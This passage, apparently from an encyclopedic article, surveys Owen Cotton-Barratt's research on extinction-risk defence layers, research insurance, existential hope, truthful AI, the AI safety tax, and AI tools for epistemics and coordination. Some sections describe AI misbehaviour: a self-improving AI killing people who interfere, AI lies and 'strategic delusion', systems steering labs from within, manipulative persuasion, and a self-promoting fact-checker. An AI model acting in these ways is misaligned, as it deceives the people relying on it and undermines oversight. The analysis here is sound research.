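The current strength of the last layer is uncertain. Some researchers favour permanently staffed underground refuges, while others think these would add little to the protection that isolated peoples, submarine crews and existing shelters already provide. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would cope best with global catastrophes, found none resilient to every kind. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios but would still depend on trade. A global catastrophe would therefore be dangerous everywhere, but not necessarily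 fatal to the species. *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, judged extinction from natural threats extremely unlikely and found it unclear whether nuclear war or a pandemic could plausibly cause it.

### Dividing effort between the layers

Let *c* be the chance that a risk gets past prevention and causes a catastrophe, *g* the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and *e* the chance that the global catastrophe then causes extinction. The overall chance of extinction is

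*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

If *c* is 0.1, *g* is 0.2 and *e* is 0.05, then *p* is 0.001. Halving any of the three halves *p*. But subtracting five percentage points halves *p* if they come off *c*, reduces it by only a quarter if they come off *g*, and eliminates it if they come off *e*. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing the layers by how many times one could halve each probability.

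When a layer of defence is almost certain to fail, halving its chance of failure is often hard. Once a large asteroid has struck, for example, there may be little anyone can do to stop the damage from becoming global, so the money should go to detecting and deflecting asteroids and to securing food supplies. When all three layers have a decent chance of working, diminishing returns favour spreading the money, because once the cheapest improvements to one layer have been made, it costs less to halve the chance of failure in another.

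This holds only for large budgets, because a small one may run out first. As when choosing between problems, a single donor should look for the cheapest next halving. Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors do not estimate what a halving costs, so their model alone cannot show that the world neglects any particular layer. They also do not settle how to divide money between different risks.

### When one cause defeats several layers

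Multiplying the probabilities is valid even if the layers do not fail independently, because each later probability is conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But these probabilities are hard to estimate. A hostile agent capable enough to get past prevention is probably also unusually good at getting past response and resilience.

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is still 0.1, but a tenth of this comes from such an agent, which has a 90% chance of getting past each remaining layer. The other risks have the same *g* and *e* as before. The agent contributes 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 to the chance of extinction, and everything else contributes 0.09 × 0.2 × 0.05, for a total of 0.009. The agent therefore accounts for a tenth of the catastrophe risk but nine tenths of the extinction risk. Food reserves that halved *e* for the other risks would reduce the total by only 5%.

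Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors recognise part of this problem. They point out that someone trying to kill everyone could anticipate survivors' plans and counter them. One of their examples is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. But they acknowledge they have not modelled how the layers interact. The interaction they mention is a milder one, in which traffic restrictions during a pandemic might delay research on a treatment.

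They discuss common causes separately, as "risk factors" that weaken many defences at once. For example, a regional war could damage the international cooperation on which other defences depend. They also describe the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted traffic to this one, which became too congested for planes to use separate routes for taxiing and take-off. They say it is an open question whether it is better to reduce risk factors or to defend against particular risks. If a hostile agent is a large part of the danger, the example above suggests putting most of the effort into prevention.

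The same caution applies to layered defences against AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Defense in Depth*, a podcast episode from April 2026, discusses one such framework used by BlueDot Impact, an organisation that trains people to work on AI risks. Layers that work well against careless or malicious people may still fail together against a capable AI system.

### Why markets and governments neglect these risks

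Even cheap defences may never exist if nobody has a reason to pay for them. Cotton-Barratt and six others, including Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill, examined this problem in *Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief. It covered synthetic biology, geoengineering, artificial general intelligence, and distributed manufacturing, which could let people make weapons without a factory.

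Their first explanation was that safety from global catastrophe is a public good. Everyone benefits from it, so even a large country gets only a small share of the benefit from its own spending. The lack of precedent makes this worse, because governments usually act after a disaster and would have to agree on the size of a danger that nobody has experienced. The costs of regulation are also concentrated on regulators and industry, while its benefits are widely spread and largely invisible when it works, so lobbying tends to be one-sided. Finally, many people who would benefit are not yet born, and politicians face elections every few years.

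They also estimated the expected yearly loss from a technological catastrophe. With world output of $70 trillion a year and a discount rate of 3%, all future output was worth more than $2,000 trillion. They assumed a 10% chance over a century, or about 0.1% a year, of a catastrophe that would destroy one tenth of that value. The expected loss is $2,000 trillion × 0.001 × 0.1, or $200 billion a year. The 10% probability came from participants at a 2008 Oxford conference on global risks, who were probably more worried than most experts, so the result is only a rough illustration.

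Because the threats were so uncertain, the brief favoured measures that would help against many of them. Governments could pay scientists to report on dangers in their own fields, commission an independent review like the Stern Review of the economics of climate change, and let researchers report safety concerns anonymously. In the longer term, governments could require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders and check customers' identities, and could fund vaccines that scientists can adapt quickly to new diseases. Nearly all of these proposals concern prevention or response, and the brief contained little on helping survivors recover, which the 2020 paper treats as a separate layer of defence.

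Marc Lipsitch, a biologist at Harvard, suggested a further reason for neglect. In the 2016 paper *Underprotection of Unpredictable Statistical Lives Compared to Predictable Ones*, he, Cotton-Barratt and Nicholas Evans argued that society usually takes less care of "unpredictable statistical lives", where probably nobody will die but a great many people might. For example, 10,000 road deaths every year and an accident that kills a million people once a century have the same average death toll, and in neither case does anyone know beforehand who will die.

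One cause of the difference is that common methods underestimate small probabilities. If an accident has a 1% chance each year, there is a 74% chance that a 30-year record will contain no examples. Another cause is that nobody can lose more than they have. A laboratory with $10 million loses the same amount whether it causes $10 million of damage or $10 billion, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. The three argued that there is no ethical reason to give these lives less protection. They added that risks that look unpredictable to each laboratory may be fairly predictable across a whole society, which gives governments less excuse for ignoring them. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that psychological factors can also have the opposite effect.

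### Insurance for dangerous research

Cotton-Barratt's most developed proposal is to require laboratories to insure the public against harm from their most dangerous research. The idea received a short mention in the 2014 brief. The main example is research that makes viruses more dangerous in order to understand them. In 2012, several groups created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between mammals. The US government later paused funding for such work and commissioned an assessment, which quantified the risk of accidents but described the benefits only qualitatively.

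In *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research*, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie (2017) proposed a way to address this mismatch. Risk experts would put a price on the danger, and that price would be added to the cost of a grant. Scientists would then judge, as they already do, whether the research was worth the money. Insurers could set the price if the law required laboratories to buy liability insurance, or a public body could set it as a charge.

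The law would probably have to make laboratories liable even when nobody could prove negligence. In 2007, foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a site at Pirbright in England through badly maintained drains. Prosecutors could not seek damages because they could not show that any particular party had been negligent, so governments, farmers and consumers bore the cost. In his notes on the proposal, Cotton-Barratt points out that it could have been much worse, since an outbreak in 2001 did £8 billion of damage. A laboratory or insurer that had to pay for such losses might have insisted on better drains.

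Robert Wiblin raised several objections in the 2018 interview that he published with Harris for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours:

- **The damage could be too large to insure.** Cotton-Barratt agreed that a bad pandemic could cost trillions, while insurers might cover tens or perhaps hundreds of billions. He would therefore cap their liability. Even a capped insurer has far more to lose than a laboratory, and so more reason to insist on safety.
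- **Someone has to estimate the risk.** He conceded that existing estimates differed by a few orders of magnitude, but pointed to insurers' experience with pandemics and to records of laboratory accidents.
- **Researchers would pay for the harm they cause without being paid for the good they do.** He replied that governments and charities already subsidise research because of its wider benefits.
- **Scientists would hate it.** He answered that the public already gives dangerous research a hidden subsidy by bearing the cost of accidents. If a research council collected the charge, the money could go to safer science.
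- **Direct regulation might be simpler, if few projects are this dangerous.** He accepted that there were few, but thought that some might be worth the risk, so a rule that considered only the danger could block valuable work.

When Wiblin asked whether victims abroad could sue, Cotton-Barratt said he didn't know and called the proposal preliminary.

The liability cap is the most serious weakness. Suppose an experiment has a one in 100,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The full expected cost is $10 million, but an insurer liable for at most $100 billion would expect to pay only $1 million. Above the cap, the judgment-proof problem returns. Farquhar and colleagues accept that regulators must still manage the most extreme risks. Insurance would therefore do less to prevent extinction, after which nobody could make a claim, than to prevent expensive accidents.

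It also works poorly for deliberate misuse, because a court might struggle to connect an attack with the paper that made it possible. The public charge avoids this problem because nobody has to prove who was responsible, but it gives laboratories a reason to lobby the body that sets the price. Either system could discourage laboratories from reporting near misses if reporting raised their costs. Farquhar and his co-authors suggest forbidding insurers from raising premiums after such reports. The 2020 paper on extinction also recommends insurance against accidents, an idea it credits to an anonymous reviewer.

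### Losing the future without extinction

Humanity could also lose its future without immediately dying out. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. Thousands of years later, a supervolcano kills everyone. If "existential catastrophe" means only extinction, the catastrophe happens at the eruption, although most of the loss came when the regime took power. Bostrom's definition already covered this case because it included the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential.

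His definition is less clear if there is a slight chance of escape. If the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe and people later escape, the loss was not permanent. If it doesn't count, the term leaves out the kind of event that people concerned about the future want to avoid. Cotton-Barratt and Ord therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value.

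If a free future is worth 100, life under the regime is worth nothing, and the chance of escape is 5%, then the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 5. An event that ended all hope of escape would reduce it from 5 to zero, and both events count as existential catastrophes. Escape would raise expected value from 5 to 100, which makes it an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. Existential hope is the chance of such an event, and the origin of life may be a past example.

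In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves suggests that on the best understanding of "potential", defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is equivalent to defining it by lost expected value. If so, the 2015 report made Bostrom's idea more precise without really replacing it. She also asks how useful the idea of a eucatastrophe is in practice. The idea has at least one advocate in SJ Beard, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. The encyclopedia article *Existential hope* cites a 2025 monograph in which Beard argues that existential hope is essential to long-term flourishing.

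Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised people to say "extinction risk" when that is what they mean, and the 2020 paper uses the term that way. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) quotes the 2015 report while criticizing researchers who assume that security means protection or the preservation of order. The criticism does not apply very well to the 2015 report, because its main example of a catastrophe is an order that nobody can overthrow.

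*Democratising Risk* raises a more troubling criticism, that the field could recommend responses that do more harm than good. The 2014 brief proposed a central register of researchers in particularly dangerous fields, and the 2020 paper mentions restricting access to dangerous information. Both measures are modest, but they increase official control. Under Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition, a policy that reduced the chance of extinction could still be a mistake if it made a permanent dictatorship sufficiently more likely.

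## What does he think should be done about AI?

Cotton-Barratt's grant from the Future of Life Institute funded work on which AI safety research to do first. Part of the plan was to measure "near-sightedness" by checking how well people had foreseen the remedies for earlier problems. Kumar quotes him as worrying that long-term work might turn out "completely confused" because researchers had imagined the wrong kind of system. In most of his later writing on AI, he proposes things to regulate or build.

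### A standard of truth for machines

In *Truthful AI* (2021), Cotton-Barratt, Owain Evans and their co-authors proposed that society hold AI systems to a higher standard of truth than people. Cotton-Barratt and Evans, then colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, shared first authorship. They worried about large-scale deception. Every reader of a misleading article sees the same words, so an expert may notice and object. But a chatbot could tell experts the truth and tell each of its other users whatever that user was most likely to believe.

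Laws and customs against lying often depend on an intention to deceive, and it is unclear whether AI systems have intentions. Evans and colleagues therefore define an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They also distinguish two properties that people often confuse: honesty, which means saying only what the system believes, and truthfulness, which means saying only what is true, apart from rare mistakes.

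A rule that required only honesty would allow for the fact that nobody can be right about everything, but it would be hard to enforce. Nobody has a dependable way to find out what an arbitrary AI system believes, and a developer could deliberately build one that is hard to interpret. The rule would also reward false beliefs. A sales assistant trained both to be honest and to sell would do best by sincerely believing that its product was better than it was, which Evans and colleagues call "strategic delusion".

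Perfect truthfulness is impossible, so they proposed that AI systems avoid "negligent falsehoods". A statement is negligent if it is unacceptably likely to be false and an AI system of its time could feasibly have recognised this. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient that two drugs are safe together. If the documents available to it contained a warning, the statement is negligent, regardless of why the chatbot made it. If all the evidence pointed to safety and a later trial found a danger, the statement was false but not negligent. The standard would vary by subject and rise as AI improved.

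To apply the standard, certification bodies would test systems before release, and adjudication bodies would judge statements that people challenged afterwards. Companies could set up these bodies themselves, or governments could require them.

A system could obey the rule and still mislead people with carefully chosen truths. Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask the system follow-up questions, such as whether a day of independent research would change their minds. A false answer could itself be a negligent falsehood. This approach works only if the system knows enough to answer and people distrust systems that refuse to answer.

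The hardest question is who decides what is true. Evans and colleagues feared that political interests might capture the evaluators and use them for propaganda or censorship, or that a mistaken consensus might become a rule. They would let an AI system defend almost any view if it expressed enough doubt. For example, it could say that the Earth seems flat to it, provided it added that almost every scientist disagrees. They also wanted evaluators to treat many judgements as provisional, give little weight to precedent, and leave human speech alone. These safeguards would limit the harm from evaluators' honest mistakes, but they offer much less protection against a government that controls the evaluators, because it could drop the safeguards.

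Evaluation also becomes harder as AI advances, because evaluators who understand a subject less well than the system must either penalise claims they cannot check or take them on trust. Evans and colleagues hoped that other AI systems could help evaluators keep up.

In 2021 GPT-3, then the best-known language model, would repeat common misconceptions, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck. Asking it to be accurate helped considerably but did not eliminate the problem. Evans and colleagues suggested training models on text filtered for truthfulness, letting them look up facts in trusted sources, and rewarding answers that people judged to be true. They proposed measuring a whole system's truthfulness by both how often it stated negligent falsehoods and how bad the worst ones were.

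Cotton-Barratt, Lizka Vaintrob and Oly Sourbut later proposed broader tests in Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025). "Flip tests" swap the company or ideology attached to a position and check whether the model's verdict changes. In a "pedantic mode" test, a model would lose marks for any statement that a careful reader could take in a false sense.

### How much safety will cost, and when

Meeting such standards takes effort that a developer could otherwise spend on making AI more capable. AI researchers call the extra effort needed to build a system safely the "safety tax". In October 2024, Cotton-Barratt published two essays about how this tax might change as AI improves.

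He starts with two kinds of safety problem. Once builders discover fire-resistant materials, they can use them in much larger buildings at little extra cost. Computer security requires continual work, because every advance in the underlying technology gives attackers new openings. Most technologies involve both kinds of problem, so he treats the safety work required as a function of capability. If developers have spent $10 billion on capabilities and need to have spent $1 billion on safety, the safety tax at that point is 10%.

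On this view, the important features of the tax are how high it rises, how suddenly, how long it stays high, and where it settles. There may be no single moment when someone "solves" safety. Developers could fairly easily pay a tax that never exceeded 0.1%, but they would need very serious coordination to pay for safety if it ever required 1,000 times as much investment as capabilities.

AI is unusual because it can change its own tax. Suppose the next level of capability needs 10,000 units of capabilities research and 10,000 of safety research, at $1 million a unit. The tax is 100%. Now suppose AI makes capabilities researchers ten times as productive and safety researchers only twice as productive. The capabilities work then costs $1 billion and the safety work $5 billion, so the tax rises to 500%. If the gains were reversed, it would fall to 20%. AI that helped rivals negotiate could also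 make a high tax easier to pay.

Cotton-Barratt thinks the tax will probably peak when AI is mildly to moderately superintelligent, meaning somewhat beyond human ability at research and strategic planning. Systems about as capable as people would struggle to threaten humanity's survival, because it would be hard for them to build an independent base of power or run a secret laboratory with enough computing power to compete. He expects that by the time AI is far beyond human ability, earlier systems will have worked out much of the theory and practice of making their successors safe.

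In the middle period, AI might automate some fields to superhuman levels long before others. He suspects capabilities research will be automated before safety research, because progress in it is easier to measure. Safety research may also need philosophical judgement about which directions are safe. He concludes that people should still work on the safety of early systems, but also prepare institutions that can commit the large extra resources safety may later require, and speed up helpful uses of AI.

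He was not very confident in this picture, and said it was better to be wrong than vague. He did not estimate in the essays how high the tax will be. The fall after the peak also depends on safety methods carrying over to new kinds of system, and he accepted that a new approach to AI could make them obsolete. His low estimate of the early risk assumes that laboratories watch for systems that try to steer them from within, which a laboratory in a hurry might not do.

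### The danger of a single project

If rivals cannot agree to accept a high tax, one solution is to have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. That project could slow down without being overtaken. Cotton-Barratt had set out the case against a single project a month earlier. He compared it to forging the One Ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, because whoever controlled it might control the rest of the world. After a 2016 workshop, he had already decided that his model for setting research priorities should separately treat the scenarios in which AI gives one group a decisive advantage.

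He deliberately made the essay one-sided, but he allowed that centralisation might be inevitable, or even the best option, since many separate projects may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad, but guessed that it would probably be harmful overall because it would concentrate power. The paper favoured looking for measures that would help whether there is one project or several.

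Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas discuss related worries about control in two essays. *The Choice Transition* (2024) is about "the emergence of history's reins", in the words of its subtitle. In *Disempowerment spirals* (2025), they describe what they consider a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe.

### Building the useful tools first

Cotton-Barratt's main proposal since then has been to speed up uses of AI that could help society handle the rest. In Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), he and Vaintrob recommend three groups of tools. The first would improve epistemics, or how people and institutions form, check and share beliefs. The second would help rivals reach agreements and verify that everyone is keeping them. The third would deal with specific dangers, for example by automating AI safety research or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

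They accept that nobody is likely to bring an important tool forward by decades, but they argue that a few months could be enough. Suppose AI will be able to design a pandemic virus 24 months from now, and a screening system that could stop anyone from ordering the virus's parts is due in 26 months. Bringing the screening forward by three months would remove the gap, even if a company would have built the same system soon afterwards.

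The methods are fairly ordinary. Developers can collect specialised data, create tests that show whether a tool works, and write software around existing models to improve their performance at a task. They can also make tools easier to use and prepare institutions to adopt them. As AI takes over more research, the people who decide how to use computing power will matter more, so Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob want to persuade them early.

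They thought that around 30% of people working on existential risk should already be focusing on this in 2025, and that more than half might eventually do so, because the area was underexplored and people could work on it in parallel instead of competing for influence over a few politicians or companies. They did not derive either figure from a model.

In Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), they answer three objections:

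- **Companies will build the tools anyway.** They reply that markets take time and have gaps. People should choose tools that bring in little profit, or demonstrate a tool's value so that companies invest sooner.
- **Better AI will make the work obsolete.** They agree that this will often happen, and so favour projects that pay off soon or produce something lasting, such as a good dataset.
- **The work will speed up AI in general.** They expect this effect to be very small for something like a negotiation tool. Automating one field of research could make it easier to automate others, and there they would count the faster progress as a cost.

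These are sensible rules for choosing projects, but whether the strategy works depends on how many projects meet them. Cotton-Barratt and Vaintrob do not estimate how many months sooner any particular tool would arrive. They also prefer speeding up good uses of AI to slowing down bad ones, partly because anyone can speed up a good use without permission. But nobody needs permission to speed up a dangerous use either, so it may be hard to control which arrives first.

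### From a loose question to a forecast

Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) introduces a series in which Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors describe such tools in more detail. One would attach context to misleading claims anywhere on the internet. Another would compare public figures' past claims, predictions and promises with what happened, at a cost of between a few cents and hundreds of dollars per person.

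In Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026), they propose a forecasting tool as easy to use as a search engine. It would work like this:

1. The user asks a loose question, such as how good British AI will be in two years.
2. The tool turns it into several questions with definite answers. One might be whether a British company will have one of the ten highest-scoring models on a named test by a given date.
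3. For each of these, a model trained for forecasting finds similar past cases, searches for other evidence and estimates a probability.
4. The tool combines the results into an answer, and explains how the precise questions may differ from what the user wanted to know. It could also give a warning on subjects where its past forecasts have been poor.

In February 2026, Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors thought a basic version was already within reach, and judged AI systems comparable to strong human forecasters. They saw good prospects for improvement, because developers can score each forecast once the outcome is known and train models on the results. Developers could also train a model only on information from before a certain date, then test forecasting methods by asking it to predict what happened next.

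But a tool with a good record on precise questions could still have chosen the wrong ones in the second step. The co-authors also point out that past cases are least helpful for some of the most important questions. Their other proposals are harder to check. A tool that simulated hundreds of possible futures for 2030 might produce coherent stories, but nobody would know until 2030 whether they were useful.

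### Trust and collusion

People could also come to trust the wrong tool, which Cotton-Barratt and Lukas Finnveden call "trust lock-in" in *AI for AI for Epistemics* (Forethought, April 2026). A widely used fact-checker could recommend itself and disparage its rivals, making it hard to replace even if it were mediocre or biased. This resembles the capture that Evans and colleagues feared in 2021, but it could happen without any official body.

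Their remedy is to make tools open to inspection, so that outsiders can settle disputes about which ones deserve trust. They don't think people worried about lock-in should hold back, because some tool will be first anyway. Organisations with good motives but little money could focus on testing other people's tools, which may cost less than building their own.

Inspection helps only where someone can recognise a right answer. A forecast eventually proves right or wrong, but there is no such test for whether a philosophical argument has made an issue clearer. If developers train AI on what people find helpful, it may learn to persuade people rather than help them. Cotton-Barratt and Finnveden say they have no clear picture of a solution. They fear that mistaken beliefs could lead people to make enormous decisions, such as handing the future to digital minds that are not conscious.

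As a tool for cooperation, Cotton-Barratt, Vaintrob, Sourbut and Rose Hadshar have sketched an AI auditor that would read one organisation's confidential records, answer agreed questions for another, and then delete the data. Rival AI developers or governments could use it to check that each was keeping a promise to slow down. But secure private channels could also help companies fix prices or help a small group plan a coup.

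The four reply that people will build these tools anyway, probably with less care, and that society may need some of them to get through the arrival of advanced AI safely. Better coordination could also help the public resist the plotters. They favour versions that are hard to abuse, such as open discussion tools and widely available software for finding weaknesses in an organisation's rules. The auditor is a harder case because its usefulness depends on keeping secrets. They concede that they have not seen a convincing analysis of which versions are safe. Cotton-Barratt and Hadshar returned to the question of cooperation and collusion in an April 2026 episode of Forethought's podcast, *ForeCast*.

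In an article for Forethought that month, they also explained why they think early choices matter so much. People who reason well are better at recognising good tools and information, which help them reason better still, while people in a distorted environment find it harder to escape. AI could strengthen both tendencies, because developers train new models partly on what older ones have written. Institutions usually adapt to new kinds of deception, but only as fast as the people in them can act.

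Hadshar and Cotton-Barratt think things could turn out well or badly. Their historical examples, including the Enlightenment and the isolation of cult members, show that such feedback exists but not how strong it will be with AI. They leave open whether it matters more to improve everyone's reasoning or that of the clearest thinkers. They expect the outcome will eventually depend more on how well AI systems themselves reason, which they do not try to cover.
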